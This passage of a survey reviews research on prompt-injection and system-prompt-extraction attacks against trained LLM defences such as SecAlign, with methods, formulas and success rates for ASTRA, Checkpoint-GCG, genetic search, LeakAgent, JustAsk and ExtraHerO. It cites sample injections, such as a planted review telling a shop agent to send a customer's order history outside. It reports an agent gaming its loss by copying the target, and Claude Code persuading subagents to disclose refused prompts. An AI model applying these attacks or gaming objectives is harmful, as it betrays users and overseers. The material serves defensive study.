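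SecAlign also seemed to withstand GCG, the gradient search from 2023. Pandya and colleagues cite earlier tests in which GCG succeeded about 60% of the time against StruQ and almost never against SecAlign. In these tests, the attacker adds to the data an instruction to print "Hacked" and an optimised string of 20 tokens, and the attack succeeds if the answer begins with that word. These success rates, like those below, measure injection, not jailbreaking or extraction.

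### An attack on the model's attention

Pandya and colleagues suspected that the search, not the defence, caused the low rates. They ran GCG on 50 examples and compared it with a version that drew its candidates at random instead of using the gradient. Both versions had the same starting strings and the same number of steps and candidates. Neither was consistently better, and the average difference between their lowest losses was close to zero. The gradient therefore contributed little here, which fits Nurlanov and colleagues' finding that a search without gradients can do about as well.

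Their own attack, ASTRA, uses the weights differently. Before a model writes a token, each of its attention heads distributes a total weight of 1 over the tokens so far. A typical model has more than a thousand heads. If the injected instruction were the only text in the input, the model would simply follow it, so ASTRA looks for a string that draws attention to that instruction and away from everything else. It minimises:

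ℒ_att(x) = Σ_h w_h ( 1 − Σ_{j ∈ J} A_h(j) )

J is the set of positions of the injected instruction, A_h(j) is the weight that head h gives to position j, and w_h is the importance of that head. A head that gives 30% of its attention to the instruction adds 0.7 × w_h to the loss. To find w_h, the attacker uses gradients to estimate how much small changes in the head's attention would affect the probability of the target text. Most heads have very little effect, so the attacker sets their importance to zero.

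The attack then has two phases. It first minimises the attention loss with the same procedure as GCG, and then uses the resulting string to start an ordinary GCG search for the target word. Pandya and colleagues tested it on 40 examples for each of two SecAlign models:

| Optimised tokens | Llama-3-8B, GCG | Llama-3-8B, ASTRA | Mistral-7B, GCG | Mistral-7B, ASTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
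| 25 | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

ASTRA's clearest advantage over GCG was on Mistral with 20 tokens, where it succeeded in 30 cases and GCG in 13. On Llama with 20 tokens, the difference was only three cases. Ordinary GCG also did much better with longer strings, so the near-zero rate in earlier tests partly reflected the 20-token limit, which real attackers don't have. But the researchers placed all the extra tokens before the injected instruction, while the original 20 came after it, so the position of the extra tokens may have contributed to the improvement as well as their number.

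### Checkpoint-GCG

Yang and colleagues instead changed where the search starts. Fine-tuning alters a model's weights in many small steps, and developers often save intermediate versions called checkpoints. Early checkpoints are still easy to attack. Checkpoint-GCG uses them as follows:

1. It runs GCG on an early checkpoint until the attack string works.
2. It uses this string as the starting point for a search on the next selected checkpoint.
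3. It repeats this until it reaches the finished model.

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a string that works on one usually needs only small changes to work on the next. To save time, the researchers attacked only some checkpoints, chosen by the size of the training gradients.

The tests of Checkpoint-GCG covered three models, with 50 examples each. On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, ordinary GCG succeeded in 6% of cases, and only marginally more when given as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG. Checkpoint-GCG succeeded in up to 96% of cases against SecAlign and up to 100% against StruQ. In a smaller test on Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, using 20 different injected instructions and target phrases, Checkpoint-GCG succeeded in 80% of cases and GCG in 15%.

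These attacks still used a separate string for each input, and the attacker had to know the whole input. The researchers therefore searched for one string that would work on many inputs. They optimised it on 10 examples and tested it on 198 others. On Llama-3-8B with SecAlign, it worked on 75.3% of those 198, while a string from ordinary GCG worked on none. If an attacker plants the first string in five documents and the attempts are independent, the chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.753)⁵, or 99.9%.

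Outsiders rarely have the checkpoints. Yang and colleagues introduced the method as a test for developers, who get checkpoints at no extra cost, but they also showed how an attacker could do without them. If both the original and the defended model are public, he can construct intermediate versions himself:

θ_α = (1 − α) θ_original + α θ_defended

As α rises from 0 to 1, the weights move in a straight line from the undefended model to the defended one. With 51 versions of the model along this line, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 examples, after an average of 1,205 steps.

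The attack can also transfer between closely related defended models. A string prepared on Llama-3-8B with SecAlign succeeded 63.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-8B, which has a newer base model and an improved version of the defence. After five further GCG steps on the target, the rate was 78.3%. Strings prepared on Mistral and Qwen never transferred. Most injection experiments have found much less transfer, but this result holds only between close relatives, so it is little evidence about closed models of unknown origin.

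### Attack algorithms written by agents

*Claudini* used coding agents to improve the attack algorithms. An agent read a library of published methods and their results, wrote a new variant, tested it with a fixed amount of computation and used the result to plan the next one. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.6 ran 100 of these experiments on the open models Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B.

The algorithm in these experiments had to find 15 tokens that would make a model write 10 randomly chosen tokens, a task unrelated to injection. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss usually means that the algorithm searches well. But an agent running GPT-5.5 found a loophole. It noticed that the attack string was longer than the target and began the search with a copy of the target inside it. This gave a very low loss but did worse than the best older method when the researchers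 later used it for injection.

The researchers then tested the finished algorithms on Meta-SecAlign, using 50 instructions that had played no part in development. They placed 20 optimised tokens in the untrusted data and again counted an attack as successful if the model output "Hacked". For comparison, they used Optuna, a program for tuning settings, to try 100 configurations of each of 25 of the older methods. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best agent-written algorithms succeeded on all 50 instructions, while the best tuned older method succeeded on 41, or 82%. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded on 92%.

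Only the algorithm carried over from the unrelated models. It still had to search for each attack string on Meta-SecAlign itself, with full use of that model's gradients, so the result does not show that strings prepared on Qwen or Gemma work on Meta-SecAlign. The test also used a single fixed target word, which is easier to plan for than the varied actions a real attacker might want. It still shows that a defence can look stronger than it is because the available search algorithms are poor.

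Claude built the winning algorithm from ADC, an older method that searches among mixtures of tokens, and a technique for scaling gradients, then adjusted the settings. The algorithm contained no fundamentally new idea. The researchers argue that developers should repeat this kind of work whenever they release a new defence.

### Adaptive attacks without the weights

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues studied how a range of jailbreaking and injection defences worked, then attacked each one using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers. Chen and colleagues later rebuilt the paper's genetic search, which needs only the defended model's answers, and one of the original authors confirmed the reproduction.

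In the tests on text tasks, a language model writes new injections after seeing up to eight earlier ones, and a judge scores how well each works. The search keeps five separate groups of up to 100 injections. Every ten rounds, each group passes its best injection to the next group. An archive keeps the best injection for each combination of length and variety of vocabulary, so that the search doesn't settle too early on one kind of text.

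The table shows results for models that Chen and colleagues trained with the Meta-SecAlign method. SEP is a collection of text tasks with injected instructions. In AgentDojo, a model works with tools such as email or banking, and an attack succeeds if the model calls the harmful tool.

| Test | Model | Fixed attacks | Genetic search, up to 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.8% | 89.1% |
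| SEP | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.9% | 93.7% |
| AgentDojo | Qwen3.6-27B | 2.2% | 78.8% |

Some of the increase comes from the number of attempts, since the fixed SEP test tries only six injections for each task. But a determined attacker could make 800 attempts. On AgentDojo, the same search succeeded against the undefended Qwen model in 65 of 80 cases (81.3%), only two more than against the defended model.

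Gong and colleagues, a rival group, also found the weakness in their tests and blame the training targets. In the forecast example, "98" is so unlike a true-or-false answer that the model can learn to reject it without learning to resist a more plausible injection. They therefore generate injected instructions whose answers are wrong but close to the right one, such as "False". On Qasper, a collection of questions about research papers, handwritten attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 7.0% of the time against the group's own defence. With adaptive versions of the attacks, the rates were 56.0% and 9.0%.

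### SecPO

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues, some of whom had worked on StruQ and SecAlign, criticised Meta-SecAlign for training on a few fixed attack templates and for using the DPO loss. DPO was designed to improve a model without letting it drift far from its starting point, but in this case the starting point is a model that follows the attacker's instructions.

The new loss, SecPO, compares the model with an ideal one that behaves as if the injection weren't there. No such model exists, but the developers can calculate what it would answer during training, because they inserted the injection themselves and still have the clean input x. They give x to the undefended model and use its probabilities:

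ℒ = − log σ( β [ log (P_θ(y⁺ | x′) / P₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (P_θ(y⁻ | x′) / P₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

The only change is that x replaces x′ in the two denominators. Suppose the undefended model, given the forecast without the injection, answers "True" with a probability of 90% and "98" with 0.01%. The half-trained model from the earlier example answers "98" with a probability of 20%, which is 2,000 times the new reference value but was only a quarter of the old one. The loss rises from 0.55 to 1.17, and training on this example pushes the weights in the same direction about 1.6 times as hard. If an injection doesn't change the undefended model's preference between the two answers, both losses have the same effect on the weights, so SecPO concentrates on the injections that work.

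The developers also replaced the fixed templates with stronger attacks, which is called adversarial training. For each of the 19,157 training pairs, a language model wrote eight injections in each of 30 rounds, using a judge's comments to improve them. The developers then trained their model on the best of these 240 injections. This took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors for Llama-3.1-8B. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, they reused the injections found on Llama.

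The table shows the effect of each change on Qwen3.6-27B. All three attacks work without the weights. TAP also uses a language model to search, with up to 800 attempts. PISmith trains a small attacking model by reinforcement learning and gives it 10 attempts.

| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | Genetic search | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| With stronger training attacks | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
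| With stronger attacks and the SecPO loss | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

The new defence's worst result is 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for Meta-SecAlign, though the two figures come from different attacks. Nearly all the improvement against PISmith came from the stronger training attacks, but the new loss made a much larger difference against the two searches with 800 attempts.

The genetic search succeeded in 8.8% of the 80 AgentDojo cases against the defended model, down from 78.8% against the undefended one. The average cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90. The defended model did about as well as the original on ordinary tasks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded presented the harmful action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one, a project's documentation included the claim that the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an extra program.

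The defence's own developers produced all these results. SecAlign also seemed almost unbreakable in its developers' tests, until other researchers attacked it with methods designed to break it. PISmith's low rate may partly reflect its small attacking model, and the main experiments used models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Chen and colleagues released the defended models, the training data and the attack code, so other groups can run the kind of white-box test that SecAlign failed.

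### Instructions that wait

Attackers can also get past Meta-SecAlign with plain English by planting an instruction that takes effect later. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, tested instructions for an agent to act only when the user says something like "thanks". In the bicycle shop, a review could contain an instruction to send the customer's order history to an outside address once the customer has thanked the assistant.

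The researchers compared each delayed instruction with an immediate one that had the same goal and was in the same document. In the first turn, the agent read the document while doing a harmless task. In the second, the user wrote the trigger. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the harmful tool. On seven models without special defences, the immediate instructions succeeded 2.4% of the time on average and the delayed ones 16.5%. The difference was largest for Grok-4.20, where the rates were 0.0% and 34.2%. Polite closing phrases worked best as triggers, perhaps because users are not watching closely by then.

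Meta-SecAlign-70B carried out 0.0% of the delayed instructions in the turn in which it read them, and 11.8% in the later turn that contained the trigger. Szczepaniak and colleagues explain that the planted text is in the untrusted data when the model first reads it, but by the second turn it is part of the conversation history, which the model treats as trusted. Meta-SecAlign's training used only single exchanges, so it had no examples of this. The defence still helped, since the undefended base model carried out 34.3% of the delayed instructions in another test in the same paper.

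The researchers recommend checking documents for conditional instructions before the model reads them. Existing detectors missed many of these instructions, but training on examples cut the attack success rate from 34.3% to about 8%. A new detector, DeFuse, cut it to 3.0% and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless text. The researchers did not design DeFuse to withstand an attacker who knows how it works.

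### Which attacker to assume

The white-box tests gave attackers information they would not have about a closed model. Researchers disagree about whether a closed model's defence should have to pass such a test.

Yang and colleagues argue from cryptography that a defence should hold even against an attacker who knows the model's weights. Kerckhoffs's principle, from the 19th century, requires a cipher to remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Claude Shannon later restated this as the assumption that the "enemy knows the system". If a defence survives an attacker with unrealistic advantages, developers can be fairly confident that it will survive weaker ones. A defence that fails as soon as the attacker learns more depends on a secret, and weights may not stay secret, because a thief or a dishonest employee could copy them and the provider could not get them back.

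White-box testing holds a model to a stricter standard than cryptographers apply to a cipher. A cipher's owner keeps the key secret and can replace it after a leak, but a trained defence has no key, so once the weights are known, the provider can only train the model again. Pandya and colleagues also let the attacker know the system prompt and the user's request, an assumption they call "often unrealistic".

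Chen and colleagues, by contrast, assume that an attacker can't get the weights of a deployed model and will use search or reinforcement learning instead. They add that gradient searches produce unreadable strings, which a filter for improbable text can easily catch. They report white-box results only in an appendix.

This describes most attacks on closed models today reasonably well, but it doesn't fit Meta-SecAlign or the SecPO models, whose weights anyone can download. Filters don't stop every attack either. Wang and colleagues got optimised injections past a guard model by including the guard in the search, although that guard screened for injections rather than improbable text.

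The history of SecAlign supports the stricter test. A developer would have expected a success rate of 0.1% after testing with handwritten attacks, or a few per cent after testing with ordinary GCG. Checkpoint-GCG and ASTRA revealed the weakness in mid-2025, and attacks that need no weights later reached similar success rates against Meta-SecAlign. For this one family of defences, the results that had seemed unrealistic best predicted how well later attacks would work.

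A white-box failure shows that a working string exists, but not how long an outsider would need to find one. Adaptive attacks without the weights give a better estimate of that time, especially when researchers report the number of attempts and the cost, as Chen and colleagues do. Providers of closed models therefore have good reason to run both kinds of test before a release. Outsiders can run only the attacks that don't need the weights, so Pandya and colleagues left OpenAI's instruction hierarchy out of their experiments, although they believe it works on the same principles as the defences they broke.

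## 2024 to 2026: automated attacks that need no weights

An attacker who sees only a target's answers can still automate the search for attacks by having a second language model write them. A program sends each attempt to the target, scores the answer and uses the score to improve the next attempt. This score replaces the token-forcing loss, which the attacker can't compute without the target's weights or probabilities.

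One way to use the score is reinforcement learning, which changes the attacking model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more probable. The other is to leave the model unchanged, show it the earlier attempts with their answers and scores, and tell it to improve on them. The genetic search that broke Meta-SecAlign uses the second method.

The program can easily score most injections by checking whether the target sent the email or called the tool. In extraction, the attacker has no copy of the hidden prompt to compare the answer with.

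### Training a model to extract prompts

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LeakAgent*, got round this problem as PLeak does, by preparing the attack on prompts they already knew. They took 146 role descriptions from a public collection, trained on 88 and kept 58 for testing. The attacking model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each round of training had four steps:

1. The attacking model receives the same short request every time and writes a query of 15 to 64 tokens.
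2. The program sends the query to a target that has one of the known system prompts.
3. It computes a reward from the similarity between the target's answer and that prompt.
4. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation adjusts the attacking model's weights to make well-rewarded queries more likely.

A reward for exact matches only would be zero for nearly every early query, and the model would learn nothing from it. Nie and colleagues therefore built a graded reward. The program slides a window as long as the system prompt along the answer and counts how many words it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the closest passage into the prompt. A greeting before the prompt thus costs little. If δ is the number of edits divided by the length of the prompt, the main part of the reward is:

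S = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(−ln δ − 0.6)))

The published formula uses the number of edits instead of the share δ, but the researchers presumably meant the share, because otherwise a single wrong word would cut S to 0.05. For the bicycle shop's 27-word prompt, an answer that needs 24 edits scores 0.08, one that needs 20 scores 0.18 and one that needs 10 scores 0.88. The attacking model therefore gets more reward for a slightly better query than for a useless one. S makes up 90% of the reward, and the rest depends on whether the answer and the prompt have similar lengths. Queries that differ from earlier successful ones earn an extra 0.2, which keeps the model from repeating the same query.

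The table gives the average similarity between the hidden prompts and the closest of several responses, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are extraction scores, not success rates. PromptFuzz changes existing queries at random and keeps the best, while in ReAct-Leak GPT-4o revises queries without any training:

| Target | Handwritten | PromptFuzz | ReAct-Leak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
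| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

LeakAgent scored highest on five of the six targets, although it led by only 0.003 on Claude 3 Haiku. It had an advantage because its attacking model was trained on the same measure, but it also scored highest on those five targets by ROUGE. Training was unstable and failed with some random seeds.

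Nie and colleagues also ran PLeak on the three open targets, whose weights it could use. It scored at most about 0.13, far below the handwritten queries, although it had recovered nearly all the role descriptions in its inventors' own tests on LLaMA-2. Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to the newer models. As a rival group, they may also have set PLeak up less well than its inventors did, so the low score is weak evidence against gradient search in general.

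LeakAgent's queries transferred moderately well between models. When the researchers sent queries prepared on the smaller Llama model to GPT-4o, the score fell by 26.4%, compared with an average fall of 37.7% across all the methods they tested this way. They also tried queries prepared on GPT-4o against 12 popular applications in OpenAI's GPT Store and reported success on all 12, compared with 9 for handwritten queries and 2 for PLeak. When they put the injection detector PromptGuard in front of the applications, LeakAgent still succeeded on all 12, while the handwritten queries succeeded on none.

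Nobody outside the companies knew the true prompts of these applications, so people who had not worked on the paper judged whether each extracted text was related to its application. A prompt that a model made up from the application's name and purpose would probably pass this test too.

The SecAlign defence resisted LeakAgent, which scored only 0.085 against it. But the defence also reduced accuracy on a test of film-review sentiment from 85.5% to 54.3%, and the defended model sometimes failed to follow its system prompt. In one case the system prompt told it to translate and correct whatever the user wrote, but when a user greeted it in French, it replied with a nearly complete copy of that prompt.

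### Three fixed queries

Automated search is only worth running if it beats a good handwritten query. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) tested three fixed, handwritten queries. One leads the model through the extraction in steps, another includes examples of good and bad answers, and the third hides the request between two harmless questions. An attempt counted as successful if the cosine similarity between the answer and the system prompt was at least 0.9.

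On GPT-4, the query with harmless questions extracted 87% to 99% of the prompts, depending on the collection. GPT-4.1 was more resistant, with success rates from 29% to 80% across the three queries and three collections. When the researchers added a sentence forbidding disclosure to the system prompts, all the rates on these two models fell to 0%, but 65% to 75% of the attempts on Gemma-2 still succeeded. The Gemma-2 figures may be unreliable, because the published table gives all three queries the same rate for each combination of open model and collection with this defence, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

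The paper also claims to beat PLeak, with exact matches for 87.4% of role descriptions on Llama compared with PLeak's 72.8%. But the researchers took PLeak's figure from Hui and colleagues, who had attacked LLaMA-2, and ran their own experiments on Llama-3. The score may be higher because the newer model follows instructions better and so is more likely to reveal its role description when asked.

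### Choosing among strategies

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its own system prompt and those of its subagents, the specialised helpers it gives tasks to. Claude Code disclosed its 6,973-token prompt, but the subagents refused to disclose theirs. The researchers then told Claude Code to use extraction strategies on the subagents, and it persuaded them to disclose their prompts.

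They turned this into a general attack, JustAsk, in which a code agent questions other models. The agent has 28 hand-designed strategies, 14 for a single message and 14 for a conversation. Some put the request into an unusual form, such as a translation or a role play, that the target's safety training may not have covered. Others use persuasion, such as claiming authority or offering a favour in return. The conversation strategies include starting with a small, harmless request and asking for a little more each time.

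To decide what to try next, the agent ranks the strategies by their upper confidence bound (UCB), a method from the mathematics of gambling machines with unknown odds:

UCB(s) = r̄_s + c √(ln N / n_s)

Here r̄_s is the success rate of strategy s so far, n_s is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is a constant that the researchers set to √2. The second term is large for strategies with few attempts, whose true success rate could still be high. In an invented example, the agent has made ten attempts on the bicycle shop's assistant:

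| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate | Second term | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 6 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Translation | 3 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Claim of authority | 1 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

The agent tries the claim of authority again, because one failure is weak evidence. If it fails a second time, its UCB drops to 1.55 and translation ranks first with 1.60. JustAsk learns only which strategy to choose. The strategies themselves never change, although the paper calls the system "self-evolving".

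The formula may have contributed little to the main results. Each target allowed 20 attempts, too few to try all 28 strategies, and the first attempt succeeded on 85% of the targets, before there were any results to learn from. A test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt gives a better idea of the formula's value. With three attempts, a plain request reached a cosine similarity of 0.801 and JustAsk 0.756. With ten attempts, JustAsk reached 0.889 and a random choice of strategies 0.867, while the plain request stayed at 0.801. Varying the strategies therefore raised the score more than the rule for choosing them did.

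Zheng and colleagues also compared JustAsk with PLeak and with Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of handwritten queries. All three attacked the same known prompt of 1,168 tokens, with three attempts each. The figures are again cosine similarities for extraction:

| Attack | DeepSeek V3 | Gemini Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raccoon | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.757 | 0.701 |
| JustAsk | 0.752 | 0.812 | 0.756 | 0.727 |
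| PLeak | 0.766 | 0.551 | 0.722 | 0.454 |

Only on GPT-4o did JustAsk come first. Its advantage is that its scores vary less from one target to the next.

### Checking prompts that nobody has published

The paper's best-known claim is that JustAsk recovered the system prompts of 41 commercial models completely or almost completely. Twelve of these were closed models, 23 had public weights and six were existing models that hobbyists and small groups had trained further. Recovery took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation for the closed models, 2.4 for the open ones and 1.3 for the retrained ones.

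The true prompt was unavailable for most of these targets, so Zheng and colleagues measured consistency. They computed two semantic similarities, one between repeated attempts with the same strategy and one between attempts with different strategies, and counted a success if the average was at least 0.7. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used the same idea in 2023.

In a few cases, the researchers could check the extracted text against independent evidence. xAI publishes the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, and the text JustAsk extracted from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to it. The text extracted from one of Claude Code's subagents had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that others had recovered from the program's files. In tests with known prompts, consistency and similarity to the true prompt rose together during a conversation, with a correlation of 0.94.

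These checks show that JustAsk can extract real prompts, but not that it did so for all 41 models, and the paper's own analysis suggests that it didn't. It classes only one result, Grok's, as verbatim. Another 29% of the results contained specific rules and priorities, and 68% contained only the model's basic identity and general principles, such as being helpful and honest, which a model could state from its training alone. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and a request to a bare model through such a service may carry no hidden system prompt.

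The strongest reason for doubt is that 11 of the 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. Six of them never named the right one, whatever strategy the agent used. Zheng and colleagues attribute the errors to text from other companies' models in the training data. But a company is very unlikely to write a rival's name into its own system prompt, so these models' consistent answers came from somewhere else. Consistency can therefore rule out a prompt that the model makes up afresh each time, but not a false claim that it learned in training.

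The researchers also ran controlled extraction tests on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast. The average similarity was 0.719 without a defence and 0.676 with a sentence forbidding disclosure. The same kind of sentence had completely stopped the three fixed queries on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. JustAsk is more flexible than those queries, but the studies also used different measures. An average of 0.719 would be well below the earlier study's success threshold of 0.9.

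### Long prompts and hidden outputs

The early extraction studies used system prompts of a few dozen to a few hundred tokens. Claude Code's instructions are many times longer, and an agent's prompt also contains descriptions of its tools, procedures and safety rules. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, tested an older attack on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity:

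| Level | Average length in tokens | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 100 | a role to play |
| 2 | about 250 | a role, and either an output format or tools |
| 3 | about 500 | role, format, tools and step-by-step procedures |
| 4 | about 600 | the same with defences against extraction |
| 5 | over 4,000 | prompts of real commercial services |

The attack became less accurate with each level on all five measures the researchers used. Prompt length is only one possible cause, because the prompts also gain new components at each level. The true prompts at level 5 come partly from public collections of leaked prompts, which may contain errors.

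In a second test, the researchers used a script that passed on only the model's final answer and hid its reasoning and tool use. This also made extraction less accurate. An agent that operates a phone for its user may show even less, returning only taps and swipes and no text in which the prompt could appear.

Their own attack, ExtraHerO, recovers the prompt in parts:

1. It starts with a template of the sections that system prompts usually have and queries the target to get a rough overall version.
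2. It divides this version into sections and attacks each one separately.
3. After each answer, it compares what it has learned with the template and rewrites the query to ask about what is missing.
4. It adds each recovered section to the text so far, which gives later queries a context that the target tends to stay consistent with.
5. It stops or restarts the work on a section when new answers add little information.
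6. It combines the sections into one prompt.

The researchers call the comparison in step 3 a "text gradient". It describes in words how to improve the query, and computing it doesn't require the target's weights.

### Why word overlap misleads

Li and colleagues also argue that the usual scores can reward a bad extraction. In their example, the hidden prompt tells an agent to access a user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One extracted version tells the agent to refuse to do each of these things, in otherwise almost identical words. Another has the right meaning but different wording, and its parts stand inside markup tags. All the scores are out of 100:

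| Measure | Opposite meaning, similar words | Right meaning, different words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 59.1 | 2.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 84.0 | 27.3 |
| METEOR | 93.8 | 25.3 |
| BERTScore | 96.7 | 86.5 |

The first three measures mostly compare words. BERTScore compares vectors that represent words in context, and it still ranks the wrong version higher.

The researchers therefore prefer to measure the similarity of whole sentences, and they add a measure called structural keyword matching. It checks for important terms from the original prompt, such as the system's identity, tools and restrictions. Filler words don't raise this score, but a keyword list can still miss a small word that reverses an instruction.

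Two further measures leave the wording aside. Functionality compares what a system does with the extracted prompt and with the original one when it gets the same ordinary requests. Adversarial utility measures how much the extracted prompt helps with another attack:

utility = ASR with the extracted prompt − ASR without it

Suppose instructions planted in product reviews succeed against the bicycle shop's assistant 20% of the time, and 50% of the time once the attacker knows which tools the assistant's prompt describes. An extraction that reveals those tools then has a utility of 30 percentage points, even if it fails to recover the discount code PEDAL20.

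Li and colleagues tested ExtraHerO on a chatbot running on GPT-4o and on six agents that operate phones, websites and computers. These are its average improvements over earlier attacks:

| Target | Accuracy of the prompt | Functionality | Adversarial utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o chatbot | 12.5% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| Six agents | 12.2% | 34.3% | 30.5% |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount on the agents and the chatbot, but only the prompts extracted from the agents became much more useful to an attacker. Prompts that earlier attacks extracted from the chatbot already reproduced its behaviour almost as well. The figures are improvements, not success rates, so much of a prompt may remain unrecovered even after a large improvement.

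### Gradients and random changes

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compared attacks that use a model's weights with attacks that use only its responses, on 80 injection tasks from AgentDojo. The white-box attack used GCG to optimise 15 tokens on either side of the planted instruction. The black-box attack used TAP, in which one model (here GPT-5) writes injections, a second scores the agent's response, and the program develops only the most promising injections further.

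On the open model Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 23.0% of attempts and TAP in 44.6%. When one injection had to work for many tasks, the rates were 24.1% and 45.2%. TAP was also faster, taking about 36 minutes for a single task compared with 90 for GCG.

The attacking model's skill mattered a great deal. TAP's success rate for reusable injections on Qwen3-4B fell from 45.2% to 10.7% when the smaller GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5. Because of safety training, some attacking models also refused to help, and some returned an injection that included a warning to the target about the injection.

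Hofer and colleagues then replaced GCG's gradient with random choices and left everything else unchanged, a test that Pandya and colleagues had introduced. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts on two of AgentDojo's four task groups, compared with about 25% for the original. RAILS had given a similar result for jailbreaking. Hofer and colleagues suggest that the gradient is a poor guide because the loss changes so irregularly from one token to the next.

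The random version still needs the weights, or at least the target's probabilities, because it computes the exact loss of every candidate. It tests 256 candidates in each of 800 steps, or 204,800 per search, whereas TAP's settings allow only about a hundred.

GCG and TAP also differed in ways other than their use of gradients. GCG searched for tokens that would make the agent begin its response with a sentence agreeing to the harmful action, but an agent can write that sentence without taking the action. TAP's attacking model received the agent's whole response, including any tool calls. It also started from a list of known injection strategies, which GCG lacked.

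Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in only about 4.5% of attempts. Claims of authority, which often worked immediately on Qwen, largely failed. Successful injections presented the harmful action as an ordinary part of a document or as a step the user's task required. Reusable injections succeeded at least once on 30% of the tasks in four independent searches, so an attacker who can retry has better odds than the single-attempt rate suggests.

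GCG strings optimized on Qwen3-4B rarely worked on other companies' models. All the strings tested had succeeded on Qwen3-4B, but fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The highest rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash was 7.7%. Within the Qwen family, between 22% and 36% succeeded. These injection tests add closed models from 2025 to the older transfer results. They give an attacker without the target's weights little reason to prefer running GCG on a surrogate to running TAP on the target itself.

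### Where the weights made a difference

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a platform for testing injection attacks and defences together. It also introduces a black-box attack in which a small Qwen model rewrites an injection in ten ways, for example as a correction from an editor or as a list of frequently asked questions. This small model makes the injection less conspicuous if a defence detects it, or more forceful if the target ignores it. Against an undefended Qwen3-4B, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on average over 13 collections of tasks, compared with 56% for a plain instruction.

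They ran GCG on only one of these collections, in which the model summarises news articles. The table gives the injection success rates on that collection:

| Defence | Black-box strategies | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 63% |
| PISanitizer | 100% | 11% |
| PromptArmor | 100% | 60% |
| PromptGuard | 99% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 82% | 2% |
| DataFilter | 68% | 4% |
| DataSentinel | 45% | 0% |
| SecAlign++ | 44% | 86% |
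| Attention Tracker | 0% | 0% |

Attention Tracker stopped both attacks, but it also blocked so many harmless documents that the application was nearly useless. The black-box attack did better against every other defence except SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign.

SecAlign++ is the only defence in the table that developers trained into the main model's weights, so GCG could search against the defence itself, and it succeeded about twice as often as the black-box attack. The other defences detect or remove injections before the main model answers. Ordinary GCG ignores them, while the black-box attack received feedback from each one. Geng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their black-box attack outperforms white-box optimisation in general. A gradient search can also take a separate detector into account, as FlashRT did, so some of GCG's low success rates may reflect how the researchers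 used it.

Success rates in *PIArena* are not comparable with those in AgentDojo because the attacks had different goals. In *PIArena*, the injection had to make the model add an advertisement, a link or a false error message to its answer, and a plain injected instruction succeeded on GPT-5 70% of the time. In AgentDojo, the injection had to make GPT-5 take a harmful action, and even optimised injections mostly failed.

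One reply to both comparisons is that poor results from a weak optimiser don't show that gradients are useless. Carlini and colleagues made the same point in 2023, and Checkpoint-GCG and the algorithms in *Claudini* have since shown how much a better search can achieve. Hofer and colleagues make a narrower claim than their headline result might suggest. They attribute the result to GCG's instability when run with a reasonable amount of computing, and note that they prepared their transfer attacks on only one model.

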